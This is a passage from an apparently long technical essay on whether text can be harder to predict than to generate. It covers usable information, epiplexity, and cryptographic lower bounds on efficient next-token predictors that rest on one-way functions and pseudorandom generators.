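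Christiano and Kulveit both accept that the loss continues to reward improvement beyond the human level. Christiano also agrees with Yudkowsky that GPT is best seen as a predictor and will probably think in ways very unlike people. But both disagree with Yudkowsky about how much one can infer from the training task about a model that is still far from the optimum. Yudkowsky treats the task's difficulty as a reason to expect unhuman thinking, while Kulveit would look at the architecture and its limits instead. Christiano expected AI to transform the world well before copying human steps stopped being useful, so he regarded the source of a model's abilities as an empirical question.

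## The view that structure depends on the observer's computing power

Yudkowsky compares models with a perfect predictor to show how hard their task can be, and Christiano and Kulveit reply that real models are far from perfect. Other researchers drop the perfect predictor and argue that the amount of structure in a text is defined only relative to how much computation the observer can do. For example, a page that prints a hash and then its 128-bit input is highly regular for an observer that can try all 2¹²⁸ inputs, but mostly noise for any feasible observer.

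### Usable information

In Shannon's information theory, the mutual information between X and Y is the amount by which knowing X lowers the entropy of Y. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans because unlimited computing power would be enough to decrypt them, but an analyst who cannot break the cipher learns almost nothing from them.

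Their alternative, predictive V-information, starts from a set V of predictors that the observer is able to use, such as all linear models or all neural networks of a certain size. Let H_V(Y | X) be the lowest average log loss on Y that any predictor in V can achieve after seeing X, and H_V(Y) the lowest without seeing X. The V-information from X to Y is the difference:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

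The set V must let a predictor ignore X, so V-information is never negative. If V contains every possible function, V-information equals Shannon's mutual information.

On the hash page, let X be the 128 random bits, Y their SHA-256 hash, and V the set of feasible predictors. By Shannon's measure, X and Y each carry 128 bits of information about the other. The V-information from the hash to the input is about zero, because a feasible predictor's loss on the input is 128 bits with or without the hash. The V-information from the input to the hash is about 256 bits, because the predictor's loss on the hash is about 256 bits without the input but falls to about zero when it has the input and can compute the hash. Xu and colleagues point out that one-way functions produce this asymmetry in general.

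V-information also violates the data processing inequality, under which no computation on X can increase its mutual information with Y. For example, if V is a set of ordinary language classifiers and Y is the topic of an encrypted message, decrypting the message raises the V-information from about zero to a substantial amount. Xu and colleagues therefore say that computation can create usable information. *Data Checklist* (2024), which uses V-information to test datasets, more cautiously states that processing creates no new information and only makes existing information more usable, so the inequality still holds. The disagreement is mostly about words, since the inequality holds for Shannon's mutual information but not for V-information.

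### Three paradoxes

V-information measures how well an observer can predict, but not how much the observer has to learn to do so. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) try to measure the second quantity. They start from three statements that classical theory supports and machine learning seems to contradict.

- Deterministic computation cannot add information. Yet AlphaZero, a program that learned chess without any human games, turned a few hundred bytes of rules into a network with tens of millions of parameters and superhuman play.
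- The order of the data makes no difference, because H(X) + H(Y | X) = H(Y) + H(X | Y). Yet multiplying two primes is easy and factoring their product is hard.
- A model trained on log loss can at best match the source of its data, so it should learn nothing that the source does not contain. Yet predicting a simple source sometimes seems to require concepts that appear nowhere in its code.

Finzi and colleagues argue that all three depend on assuming an observer with unlimited computation.

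### Separating structure from noise

One way to send someone a dataset is to send a program that assigns probabilities to possible datasets, followed by the data compressed with those probabilities. The total length is the length of the program plus its log loss. Finzi and colleagues consider only programs that can compute a probability, and draw a sample, within T steps. Let P* be the program that minimises the total:

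P* = argmin ( |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)] ),

where |P| is the program's length in bits and E is the average over the source. Then

- the epiplexity of X is S_T(X) = |P*|, the length of that program;
- the time-bounded entropy of X is H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)], the log loss that remains.

Epiplexity is short for "epistemic complexity". X usually stands for a whole dataset. A dataset of coin flips has high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, because no program predicts the flips better than a tiny one that gives every bit a probability of 1/2. A dataset that repeats 01 has little of either.

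A regularity counts as structure only if it saves more bits than it takes to describe. On the pages of two-digit prime factors, the rule about last digits saves 2.07 bits a page. If the rule adds 1,000 bits to the program, it is worth including once the dataset has more than about 480 pages. This is one reason epiplexity usually grows with the size of the dataset.

### A 128-bit seed and a million bits

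Suppose a pseudorandom generator with 2,000 bits of code expands a random 128-bit seed into a million bits. How much information do those million bits contain?

| Measure | Approximate value |
|---|---|
| Shannon entropy | 128 bits |
| Kolmogorov complexity of a typical output | 2,100 bits |
| Time-bounded entropy, efficient observer | 1,000,000 bits |
| Epiplexity, efficient observer | a small constant |
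| Time-bounded entropy, observer able to try every seed | 128 bits |
| Epiplexity, observer able to try every seed | 2,000 bits |

The Shannon entropy is 128 bits because only the seed is random. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that prints a particular string, however long the program takes to run. Here that program consists of the generator's code and the seed, and it runs quickly, so adding a time limit would not make the string look random. But writing the program requires the seed, which a predictor does not have.

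The figures for the efficient observer follow from a theorem. Suppose a generator stretches a k-bit seed to n bits, and no efficient test can tell its output from random bits with an advantage above ε. Finzi and colleagues prove that the time-bounded entropy is greater than n − 2 − nε and at most n + c, while the epiplexity is at most c + nε, where c is a small constant. With n at a million and ε at one in a billion, nε is 0.001 bits. The proof is by contradiction. If an efficient program gave the generator's outputs noticeably more probability than random strings, it would be a test that could tell the two apart. The theorem concerns seeds of growing length, but 128 bits are enough in practice.

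A deterministic program has therefore raised the time-bounded entropy from about 128 bits to about a million, but it has created almost no structure that an efficient observer can use. The rise in entropy is close to what cryptographers call pseudoentropy. If the seed were printed before the million bits, an efficient observer could run the generator, which would leave 128 bits of entropy and about 2,000 bits of epiplexity.

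### Estimating epiplexity from training runs

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues use neural networks. To measure what a network has learned, they estimate the length of a description of its training run. Counting the bits in its parameters would greatly overstate what it has learned, since a huge network has just as many parameters when it is trained on only a few documents.

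The simpler estimate, based on prequential coding, is the area between the training loss curve and the final loss. Suppose the loss falls in a straight line from 8 bits a token to 3 over the first billion tokens and then stays at 3. The area is 2.5 billion bits, which is the estimate of how much the model has absorbed. Random data give no area because the loss never falls, and trivial data give little because the loss falls immediately. The estimate is a heuristic because it subtracts one upper bound from another and does not guarantee that a program of the estimated length runs within the time limit.

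*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) describes the more rigorous estimate. A teacher network trains on real data. A student network generates candidate texts using random numbers that the sender and receiver share, and the sender selects one so that the selected texts follow the teacher's probabilities. The student trains on the selected text, and the process repeats. The sender transmits only the index of each selected candidate, which takes about as many bits as the KL divergence from teacher to student. The receiver can then repeat the student's training exactly.

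With either method, training a network of N parameters on D tokens and applying it to a dataset of M tokens takes about 6ND + 2NM operations. For each computing budget, Finzi and colleagues look for the network and training length that give the shortest total description. Requential coding is usually 2 to 10 times slower than the simpler method, whose estimate is usually several times larger, but the two methods rank most of the datasets similarly.

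One experiment used elementary cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are each 0 or 1. A fixed rule, given by an eight-entry table, determines each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. The experiment compared three generators that differed only in this table. Networks were given a row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later, with description lengths calculated for 100 million tokens. Under rule 15, which produces periodic patterns, the loss fell almost at once, so time-bounded entropy and epiplexity were both low. Under rule 30, the loss did not fall, so time-bounded entropy was maximal and there was no measurable epiplexity. Under rule 54, the loss kept falling slowly, and epiplexity was high.

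They also compared 5 billion tokens each of web text, chess games and small images. Text had the most epiplexity and images the least, even though images had the most information in total. More than 99% of the information in the images was random.

Published scaling laws, which describe how loss falls with model size and data, allow estimates for larger datasets. If the part of the loss that depends on data falls as (D₀/D)^β, the area under the curve for M tokens and unlimited computation is

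S = β/(1 − β) × D₀^β × M^(1−β).

For language, Finzi and colleagues use β = 0.285 and D₀ = 1.49 billion. With these values, a trillion tokens contain about 90 billion bits (11 gigabytes) of structure, about 3% of the total information. Their constants for images of 32 × 32 pixels give about 5 billion bits. These figures use the simpler estimate, so they are probably too high.

### The order of the data

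Let X be n random bits and Y = f(X), where f is a one-way permutation, a one-way function that maps each n-bit string to a different n-bit string. In Shannon's theory, the total entropy is n bits whether X or Y comes first. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for an efficient observer, the total time-bounded entropy is larger when Y comes first, and that the gap exceeds any fixed multiple of log n once n is large enough. This is because their models can draw samples as well as assign probabilities. A model that gave the correct X a reasonable probability given Y would also sample it reasonably often, and so would invert f.

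The guaranteed gap is small compared with the n bits it might reach, but it still implies that an efficient model that predicts Y from X almost perfectly must violate Bayes' theorem if it also predicts X from Y, because the two sets of probabilities cannot agree.

The same thing happened in training. Finzi and colleagues ran rule 30, which many believe is hard to reverse, for eight steps. The loss of a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, reached the entropy when the network predicted the end state from the start state, but stayed above the entropy when it predicted the start from the end.

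Finzi and colleagues trained networks of 1 million to 160 million parameters on chess games written either as the moves followed by the final board or in the reverse order. Working out the board from the moves only requires tracking the pieces, while recovering the moves from the board takes inference. With enough computation, the board-first games had both higher time-bounded entropy (noise) and higher epiplexity (structure). After further training on 50,000 examples, the board-first model matched the moves-first model on chess puzzles and was clearly better at judging which side was ahead.

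Finzi and colleagues attribute this advantage to a richer representation of the board. The layout may also have helped, since the judging task shows a board followed by an answer, much like the board-first games, whereas the puzzles consist of moves.

### When the learner needs more structure than the generator

In the examples so far, limited computation has mostly made structure look like noise. It can also force a learner to acquire structure that the program generating the data lacks. Finzi and colleagues cite a 2019 version of Sutskever's murder mystery example, in which the writer never has to solve the case, and two of their experiments reproduce this situation.

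In one experiment, the generator runs rule 30 for four steps on 32 cells but hides up to five of the starting cells from the network. The loss settles at one bit for each hidden cell, which is the entropy. The computation needed to reach that loss grows exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as it would if the network were trying every combination and eliminating those that don't match. The measured epiplexity also grows with the number of hidden cells.

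The other experiment allows an inference that takes less computation. The generator draws a random table of the probabilities that each of eight symbols will follow another, prints it with some parts missing, and then prints 512 symbols sampled from the full table. To predict well, a network has to use the printed entries and estimate the missing ones from the symbols so far, whereas the generator does no estimation. Epiplexity was highest when only part of the table was missing, because the network then needed both skills.

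A learner may also need extra structure because it lacks the compute to run the program forward. Applying a small table 64 times exactly predicts the state of rule 54 after 64 steps. Finzi and colleagues compared networks that predicted the final row directly with networks that wrote out 16 rows, four steps apart. With little compute, direct prediction gave the shorter total description, and its epiplexity rose as compute increased. Above a certain amount of compute, writing out the rows became the better method, and epiplexity dropped sharply.

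Their explanation is that the direct networks learned about gliders, patterns that move along the row and collide in regular ways, while the others learned the short rule and applied it repeatedly. This is plausible, but they inferred it from the description lengths and did not inspect the networks. They also think there is probably no fixed limit on how far the epiplexity of a program's output can exceed the program's length, but they have not proved this. For natural data, they expect more computation to reveal more structure, because simulating the underlying physics is far from feasible.

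### What this changes in the first two views

On this account, the random bits after a hash are time-bounded entropy for every feasible predictor, so hash pages are a poor illustration of Yudkowsky's argument. The experiments with partly hidden inputs support him much better, because a predictor with limited computing power has to learn a kind of inference that the generator does not use.

The account also makes Christiano's rock-paper-scissors example precise. For a player who cannot break the cipher, the encrypted message has no V-information about the opponent's move. Kulveit's "cognitive economy" resembles the trade-off between program length and log loss. But under rule 54, the networks that had too little computation for the exact method needed the longer description, so we can't conclude from his argument that less computation always means less to learn.

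This also weakens the claim that prediction forces a model to discover the process behind a text. If Finzi and colleagues are right about the gliders, the limited networks improved by learning regularities in the results of the process, and learning the process itself became worthwhile only with more compute.

### Objections and follow-up work

Because epiplexity changes with the observer, one could object that it is not a property of the data. Finzi and colleagues accept the dependence and regard it as the point of the definition. It still complicates comparisons, because one dataset might have more epiplexity than another at one computing budget and less at a higher one. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) therefore reports epiplexity only alongside a stated class of models, resource budget and coding convention. Epiplexity also depends on what the observer already knows.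 *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the idea to markets, notes that the epiplexity of simulated price paths can collapse once the learner has the simulator's code.

In practice, the class of models is limited to transformers trained in a particular way, rather than including all programs. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that this restriction and imperfect training settings introduce errors, but argue that the errors are unlikely to reverse large differences between datasets. Still, the choice of network clearly affects the numbers, since Qiu and colleagues found that larger networks needed shorter descriptions than smaller ones to reach the same loss.

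We think a more serious problem is that the formal definition limits the length and running time of the best program, but not the difficulty of finding it. For example, the definition counts the key as structure in the pages of messages encrypted under a single secret key, even though training might never find it. Finzi and colleagues themselves use sources with a hidden key to prove that epiplexity can grow without limit (at least as fast as log n) if one-way functions exist. Their estimates largely avoid the problem because the programs they measure include the training run. They also mention that one could restrict the definition to models that a given training procedure can reach.

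The later work on requential coding partly answers the objection about estimation. Qiu and colleagues confirm that the simpler estimate is not a valid code and find that it is well above the requential one. Using the rigorous method on 5 billion tokens of each kind of data, they again find the most structure in text, less in images and very little in random or repeating strings. Even this method probably overestimates structure, since the description only grows during training, even when the network forgets something.

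Finzi and colleagues suggest that models trained on data with more structure, as measured by epiplexity, should do better on unfamiliar tasks, though they say this is not guaranteed. Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, call the idea "largely untested". They trained one small model on each of five kinds of text and found a correlation of 0.88 between epiplexity and average accuracy on other tasks, which is encouraging but rests on only five points. When they then chose training data to increase an approximation of epiplexity, models with 1.3 billion parameters averaged 43.3% accuracy, against 42.8% with the best existing method and 42.2% without selection.

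*PRECOCIAL* (2026), which trains small networks on the output of computer programs before they see text, found a more mixed pattern. Across broad groups of programs, higher epiplexity was associated with better text prediction later (a rank correlation of −0.64 with perplexity, where lower is better). But in two of three automated searches for good programs, the final program led to better predictions than an earlier one that had more epiplexity. Epiplexity measures how much there is to learn, and some of that may not help with the next task.

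## When no efficient next-token predictor exists

Yudkowsky's narrower claim, that some texts are harder to predict than to generate, is a mathematical claim about sources. Since the 1990s, computer scientists have studied whether an efficient next-token predictor can come close to the entropy of a given source and, if not, how small its excess loss over that entropy can be. If one-way functions exist, some sources force a excess loss on every efficient predictor, and it can be nearly as large as the length of the text. If one-way functions don't exist, the excess loss essentially disappears.

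### Generators and evaluators

*On the Learnability of Discrete Distributions* (Kearns, Mansour and colleagues, 1994) distinguishes two ways to represent a source: a generator, which turns random bits into a text, and an evaluator, which takes a text and returns its probability. By the chain rule, any next-token predictor provides an evaluator. A source with an efficient generator but no efficient evaluator therefore has no efficient predictor that is exactly right.

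They found such sources among very simple circuits, in which each printed bit is 1 if at least one of up to three hidden random bits is 1. The hidden bits include variables x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, and a switch for every pair of variables. For each pair, the circuit prints the switch and then a second bit, which is 1 if the switch or either variable is 1.

Consider a text with three variables in which the switch for the pair x₁, x₃ is 1, the other two switches are 0, and all three second bits are 1. These switch values occur with probability 1/8. Given them, the second bits are all 1 exactly when x₁ or x₂ is 1 and x₂ or x₃ is 1, which holds for five of the eight settings of the variables. The text therefore has probability 1/8 × 5/8 = 5/64, and an evaluator that returns this value has in effect counted the five settings. With hundreds of variables, a text can encode any list of such conditions.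 Counting the settings that satisfy them is as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP, and computer scientists generally believe that no efficient algorithm can do it.

Kearns and colleagues also proved that a learner who sees only the output can reconstruct the circuit exactly, in polynomial time as long as each gate has few inputs. A gate with k inputs prints 0 with probability 1/2ᵏ, so the frequency of zeros gives the number of inputs. The frequency with which several gates print 0 together gives the number of distinct inputs they have in total. The learner then has a complete description of the process and can write new texts, but still can't compute how probable a text is.

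This result concerns exact probabilities for the hardest texts. If those texts are rare, or if good approximations are easy to compute, an efficient predictor could still have a tiny average excess loss.

A distribution can have an efficient evaluator but no efficient next-token predictor. In *Evaluation May Be Easier Than Generation*, Naor describes distributions for which a learner can efficiently find an evaluator although generation is hard. An efficient next-token predictor would make generation easy, so these distributions have none. Lin and colleagues proved a related result in 2021. As Du, Mei and Eisner (2023) explain in *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention*, for some sources a complete string can be scored quickly, but the next-token probabilities are NP-hard even to approximate. A predictor for such a source needs running time, or a number of stored parameters, that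 grows faster than any polynomial.

*Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) adapts this argument to the practical problem of making a model's output always satisfy some rule. Suppose a language model writes puzzles, each followed by a proposed solution, and a filter discards every text whose solution is wrong. If P ≠ NP, no efficient next-token model can have exactly the distribution of the remaining texts. Such a model would give a positive probability only to puzzles that have solutions, so anyone could use it to decide whether a puzzle has one. The theorem doesn't rule out a good approximation.

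Unlike hash pages, these filtered texts may have no efficient generator. If correct solutions are rare, writing texts and discarding the wrong ones can take exponentially long. Text can be easy to generate but hard to predict only if some problems are hard to solve yet easy to produce together with their solutions. One-way functions provide such problems, but nobody has shown that P ≠ NP implies that one-way functions exist.

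### From exact probabilities to average loss

Cao and Vempala's factoring page has this form. In their formal version, a page has n characters and each prime has n/4 digits. The generator draws random numbers of that length until two pass a primality test. This search takes polynomial time on average.

Their assumption that no efficient algorithm factors more than 1% of such products also limits the loss. If a model gives the correct factors an average probability of at most 1/100, its average loss on them is at least log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, although the factors have no entropy once N is on the page. (If the probability varies from page to page, the average loss is higher still.)

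Cao and Vempala conclude that the statistical distance between the model's pages and the true ones is at least 0.99, which requires a slightly stronger assumption. Suppose a tenth of all products are somewhat weak, and a model has a one-in-ten chance of factoring each of these but cannot factor any others. It succeeds on only 1% of random products, but if it prints only weak products, its pages are at a distance of only 0.9 from the true ones. In general, a success rate of at most s guarantees a distance of at least 1 − √s, so 0.99 follows if no efficient algorithm succeeds more than 0.01% of the time. The usual cryptographic assumption is much stronger.

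Mazor and colleagues state it as follows. A one-way function is a family of functions fₙ, one for each length n, that map n bits to n bits and take polynomial time to compute. For every polynomial-time algorithm A and a uniformly random input x,

Pr[ fₙ(A(fₙ(x))) = fₙ(x) ] ≤ ε(n),

where ε is negligible, meaning eventually smaller than one over any polynomial. A succeeds if it finds any input with the right output, even if it isn't x. It may also use a polynomial amount of advice, prepared in advance for each length at any cost. This makes the definition suitable for trained models, whose parameters are a kind of advice that took a great deal of computation to prepare.

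The calculation for the factoring page also applies to a page that prints f(x) and then x, so the excess loss of any efficient predictor eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of log₂ n. For example, if n is a million and the success rate is below 1/n¹⁰, the excess loss is at least 199 bits, which is small compared with a million bits. Finzi and colleagues obtained the same kind of guarantee for one-way permutations.

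The definition alone doesn't guarantee much more, because a one-way function may reveal most of its input. It could copy all but √n bits of x into its output and scramble only the rest. A predictor would copy the visible bits at no loss, and its loss on the rest would be at most √n bits, or 1,000 bits when n is a million.

### A gap proportional to the length of the text

To get a larger gap, Mazor and colleagues use a pseudorandom generator. Formally, this is a family of efficiently computable functions g that stretch n bits to ℓ(n) bits, with ℓ(n) > n. For every efficient test T that answers 0 or 1,

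| Pr[ T(g(x)) = 1 ] − Pr[ T(y) = 1 ] | ≤ ε(n),

where x is a random n-bit seed, y is a random string of ℓ(n) bits, and ε is negligible. The restriction to efficient tests is essential. If g doubles the length, at most one 2n-bit string in 2ⁿ is an output of g, so a test with unlimited time could try every seed and recognise the outputs almost perfectly. Håstad, Impagliazzo, Levin and Luby showed in 1999 how to build a pseudorandom generator from any one-way function.

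The source in Mazor and colleagues' theorem draws a random n-bit seed x and outputs g(x), which is 2n bits long, followed by x. Since x determines the whole text, the entropy is n bits. An efficient compressor can also reduce the text to exactly n bits by keeping only x, because g(x) can be recomputed from it. Mazor and colleagues prove that, if one-way functions exist, there is a g for which every efficient next-token model has an excess loss of at least (1 − ε)n, for any constant ε > 0, once n is large enough.

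| | Loss on g(x), 512 bits | Loss on x, 256 bits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect predictor | 256 | 0 | 256 |
| Lower bound for efficient predictors | about 512 | 0 | about 512 |
| Uniform guessing | 512 | 256 | 768 |

The proof turns any better model into a test that breaks g. With ε = 0.1, a better model is an efficient one whose excess loss is below 0.9n. The model's excess loss on the first 2n bits can't be larger than its excess loss on the whole page. Those bits have at most n bits of entropy, so the model's average loss on them is below 1.9n, which is 486.4 bits when n is 256. The test accepts a 512-bit string if the model's loss on it is at most 507 bits, which means the model gives the string at least 2⁵ = 32 times the probability that uniform guessing would. Computing this loss takes only 512 next-bit predictions.

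At most 3.1% of random strings can pass the test. A string must have at least 32 times the average probability to pass, and because the model's probabilities for all 512-bit strings add up to 1, at most one string in 32 can be that likely. If only 4% of g's outputs passed, the other 96% would each have a loss above 507 bits, and the average would be above 486.7, which is too high. So more than 4% of g's outputs must pass. As n grows, this guaranteed share rises towards 5%, while the limit for random strings stays at 3.1%. The definition of a pseudorandom generator rules out an efficient test for which such a gap persists, so the model can't exist. For other values of ε, the threshold is 2n − c bits, where c is a constant larger than log₂(2/ε).

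The bound is 512 rather than 768 because the proof uses only the bits printed before the seed. An efficient predictor would probably have a large loss on the seed too, since finding it from g(x) is another search. But no higher bound holds for every generator, because some pseudorandom generators copy most of the seed into the output and stretch only a short secret part. On their pages, a predictor can guess the first 2n bits uniformly and then copy most of the seed from them, so its total loss is only slightly above 2n.

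Longer outputs make the gap larger relative to the length of the text. If g stretches n bits to n¹⁰, then by the same argument every efficient predictor's loss is within any chosen percentage of n¹⁰, or nearly one bit per bit of text, although the entropy is still n. The gap could not be much larger, because uniform guessing never loses more than one bit per bit of text.

The theorem is asymptotic, so it implies nothing about 256-bit seeds in particular. For any fixed seed length, a large enough program could store the output for every seed. The table therefore assumes that the generator is already hard to break with 256-bit seeds, as designers of practical generators intend.

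### If one-way functions do not exist

The theorem depends on the assumption that one-way functions exist. If they don't, every source with an efficient generator also has an efficient next-token predictor that is approximately right. Arnon and colleagues credit this result to 1990 work by Impagliazzo and Levin, while Mazor and colleagues derive it from a 1989 paper by Impagliazzo and Luby.

Impagliazzo and Levin proved that a task called universal extrapolation is possible if and only if one-way functions do not exist. *Non-Trivial Zero-Knowledge Implies One-Way Functions* (2026) defines the task as follows. A program M uses random bits r to produce an output M(r). An algorithm N is given only the output and has to return bits r′ that could have produced it. For any polynomial p chosen in advance, the pair (r′, M(r)) must be within a statistical distance of 1/p(n) of the pair (r, M(r)).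 So N has to return each string that could have produced the output about as often as that string really does, rather than just find one.

A predictor can use N to reconstruct the generator's hidden inputs. Suppose the generator has printed ten tokens, and let M be the same generator stopped at that point. Given the text so far, N returns hidden inputs that fit it. The predictor runs the full generator on these inputs and records the eleventh token. It repeats this process a thousand times and uses each token's frequency as its probability. On the page about 5561, N would return 67 and 83, and the predictor would give the digit 6 a probability close to 1. *Optimal Coding for Randomized Kolmogorov Complexity and Its Applications* (Hirahara, Lu and Nanashima, 2024) uses the same kind of estimate to show that, if one-way functions don't exist, every source with an efficient generator is predictable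 on texts that make up most of its probability.

An algorithm that inverts functions might always return the same input for a given output, which would bias these frequencies. The standard remedy is to invert a modified function that outputs the text so far along with a few bits of a random hash of the hidden inputs. If about a thousand hidden inputs fit the text, ten hash bits leave about one of them, and different hash bits leave a different one. Mazor and colleagues note that an algorithm can predict a particular source if it inverts just one such function half the time.

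The guarantee is a small statistical distance, which does not by itself ensure a low log loss. A model that gives zero probability to one rare text has an infinite loss on that text. Mixing a small amount of uniform guessing into the model's predictions solves this. The loss on any text is then at most a few bits more than the text's length in bits, and texts on which the model is badly wrong are rare enough to add very little to the average loss.

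The result requires that no efficiently computable function be hard to invert at infinitely many input lengths, even if those lengths are scattered. This is slightly stronger than requiring that ordinary one-way functions don't exist. With that qualification, the gap between generating and predicting exists if and only if one-way functions do. Arnon and colleagues call it unreasonable to assume that every efficiently computable function can be inverted, because that would rule out cryptography, though they add that there may be surprises.

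### Prediction and compression

These results show that efficient prediction and efficient compression are not equivalent if one-way functions exist. Arithmetic coding turns every efficient predictor into an efficient compressor, but the page that ends with its seed has a perfect compressor and no good efficient predictor. The compressor can read the seed before it writes anything, while a predictor has to assign probabilities to all of g(x) before it sees the seed.

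Mazor and colleagues prove that the reverse does hold for monotone compressors, meaning those that preserve the dictionary order of texts. A compressor's surplus is the number of bits by which its average output length exceeds the entropy. An efficient monotone compressor with surplus δ yields an efficient next-token predictor with excess loss at most δ. Conversely, arithmetic coding, which preserves order, turns a predictor with excess loss δ into a monotone compressor with surplus at most δ + 2.

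Converting a compressor into a predictor starts with decompressing random bits. A text with a ten-bit compressed form comes out at least one time in 1,024, because that is how often random bits begin with that form. This defines a source whose probabilities are high enough for prediction, but the predictor still needs the probability that a text begins with a given prefix. All texts with the same prefix are next to each other in dictionary order. If the compressor preserves order, the random strings that decompress to them also form one block. Two binary searches find the ends of the block, each taking about 256 steps for 256-bit strings, and the block's share of all such strings is the probability of the prefix. The probability of a next token is the probability of the prefix with that token added, divided by the probability of the prefix alone.

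Storing only each page's seed loses the sorted order of the pages. Given the first 400 bits of a page, at most a handful of the 2²⁵⁶ possible seeds are likely to match, and they could be anywhere in the list of seeds. Binary search therefore can't find them, and if one-way functions exist, no other efficient method works for every generator.

Delétang and colleagues, whose paper popularised the slogan, had proposed a simpler conversion. It appends each possible next token to the text so far, compresses the result, and halves the token's weight for every extra bit this takes. The compressor doesn't have to be monotone, but errors can accumulate because compressed lengths are whole numbers of bits. Mazor and colleagues illustrate this with a source that prints one of two symbols, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. The weights can only be equal or differ by a factor of 2, 4, 8 and so on. The best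 choice is 2 to 1, which gives an excess loss of 0.014 bits a symbol, or 14 bits over a thousand symbols. The conversion by Mazor and colleagues adds no loss beyond the compressor's surplus, however long the text is.

They suggest that monotonicity helps explain why, in experiments, compressors built from language models rival the best available, while language models built from ordinary compressors predict rather badly. They also mention a simpler explanation, which is that large language models use far more computation than ordinary compressors.

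Liu and Pass (2020) prove in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* that universal extrapolation is infeasible if and only if it is mildly hard on average to find the length of the shortest program that prints a given string within a polynomial time limit. Mildly hard on average means that every efficient algorithm gets this length wrong for a noticeable share of strings. So if one-way functions exist, no efficient algorithm can reliably tell how far a string can be compressed into such a program.

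When a page ends with its seed, anyone who knows g and the page's layout can compress the page to its entropy. But, as with the factoring page, knowing how the page was made is not enough to predict it efficiently.

### Pseudoentropy and the exact size of the gap

Pseudoentropy gives the size of the gap for any source, not just the family covered by the theorem about g(x) and its seed. A source has pseudoentropy of at least h if no efficient test can distinguish it from some other source whose true entropy is at least h. For example, the million bits generated from a 128-bit seed have pseudoentropy of about a million bits.

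On a page that ends with its seed, this definition gives too low a figure for next-token prediction. A test that sees the complete page can run g on the last 256 bits and compare the result with the first 512, so it can distinguish this source from any with much more than 256 bits of entropy. A next-token predictor can't make that comparison because it has to predict g(x) before it sees the seed. The appropriate measure is next-block pseudoentropy with each token as a block, since it considers each token together with only the text before it.

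Let Y₁, …, Yₙ be the tokens of a text, let I be a position chosen uniformly at random, and let Y_{<I} be the text before that position. The next-block pseudoentropy of the source is at least k if there is a substitute token Z such that

- H(Z | Y_{<I}) ≥ k/n, so that the substitutes have at least k bits of entropy in total over the n positions;
- no efficient test can tell the pair (Y_{<I}, Z) from the pair (Y_{<I}, Y_I), which has the real next token.

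The next-block pseudoentropy gap is the next-block pseudoentropy minus the true entropy. For the source with 256-bit seeds, no efficient test can detect the change if a coin flip replaces any of the first 512 bits, so the next-block pseudoentropy is at least about 512 bits and the gap is at least about 256 bits.

A source has a small next-block pseudoentropy gap if and only if some efficient procedure can generate it one token at a time, from only the text so far, with a small excess loss. Arnon and colleagues state this central result and attribute it to Vadhan and Zheng (2012) and Agrawal and colleagues (2019).

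If an efficient predictor has an excess loss of δ, the gap is at most about δ. The predictor's log loss can serve as an efficient test, so its average must be about the same on the substitutes as on the real tokens, namely the real tokens' entropy plus δ. No predictor's average loss can be lower than the entropy of what it predicts, so the substitutes have at most about δ more bits of entropy than the real tokens. Vadhan and Zheng proved the converse, which is harder: if every efficient predictor has an excess loss of at least δ, then there are substitutes with about δ extra bits of entropy that no efficient test can distinguish from the real tokens.

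Together, the two directions mean that the lowest loss an efficient predictor can reach on a source equals the source's next-block pseudoentropy, up to an error smaller than one over any chosen polynomial. For texts made of bits, Mazor and colleagues add that this pseudoentropy is also within two bits of the shortest average length an efficient monotone compressor can achieve.

Arnon and colleagues allow a broader class of models than Mazor and colleagues do. Their procedures only have to draw each token at random, not compute its probability, and this includes models that can write a text but can't score it. They also prove a version for fixed sizes. If tests up to a certain size can't detect the substitutes, no procedure below a related size can match the source. The two sizes are related by a polynomial that depends on the text's length and the vocabulary's size. They don't specify this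 polynomial, so the theorem doesn't yet give usable limits for a particular language model.

The limit holds however a model is trained, and even for a different procedure at each position in the text. More data, a better architecture or a better training method can't help, as long as the computation for each token stays efficient and only the text itself carries information from one token to the next. (Models with hidden memory, or that write in a different order, can sometimes do better.)

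None of these theorems determines how large the gap is for ordinary text. Measuring it would require knowing both the entropy of the text and the lowest loss that any efficient predictor could reach, and nobody knows either. Goldberg and colleagues point out that such hardness results usually cover all efficiently generated sources at once, and that more restricted learning tasks are more likely to have efficient solutions. Du and colleagues call the NP-hard sources in Lin's result artificial, but argue that ordinary language may present a milder version of the same difficulty. People choose words to achieve something, so predicting the next word can require working out where the sentence is going. But people speak in real time, so they probably don't search through every possible continuation, and a predictor that looks only a little way ahead may be able to predict their words well.

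## How the order of the text and extra memory change the difficulty

The limits in the last section apply to models that write from left to right and carry only the text from one token to the next. Without these two conditions, some hard sources become easy, because their difficulty comes from the way a model reads or writes the text, but others stay hard in every order.

### Printing the input first

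If f is a one-way function, a page that prints f(x) and then x is hard to predict from left to right. It is easier to predict if x comes first, because the predictor can then compute f(x). When f is SHA-256 and x is 128 random bits, putting x first reduces the loss from about 384 bits to 128, and 128 bits is the entropy of the page in either order.

Reordering doesn't make every source easier to predict. Suppose a page contains only the output of a pseudorandom generator, without the seed. Arnon and colleagues point out that these bits look random in any order fixed in advance. If some such order made them predictable, a test could put the bits into that order and break the generator. An efficient predictor therefore has a loss of nearly one bit per bit of text, whichever fixed order it uses.

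### Private memory

An ordinary program can write both kinds of page because it stores information it hasn't printed. Arnon and colleagues study samplers with k bits of private state. At each step, the sampler receives the text so far and k bits from the previous step, writes a token, and passes k new bits to the next step. A sampler with 128 bits of state can draw a seed, keep it, and use it to print a million pseudorandom bits.

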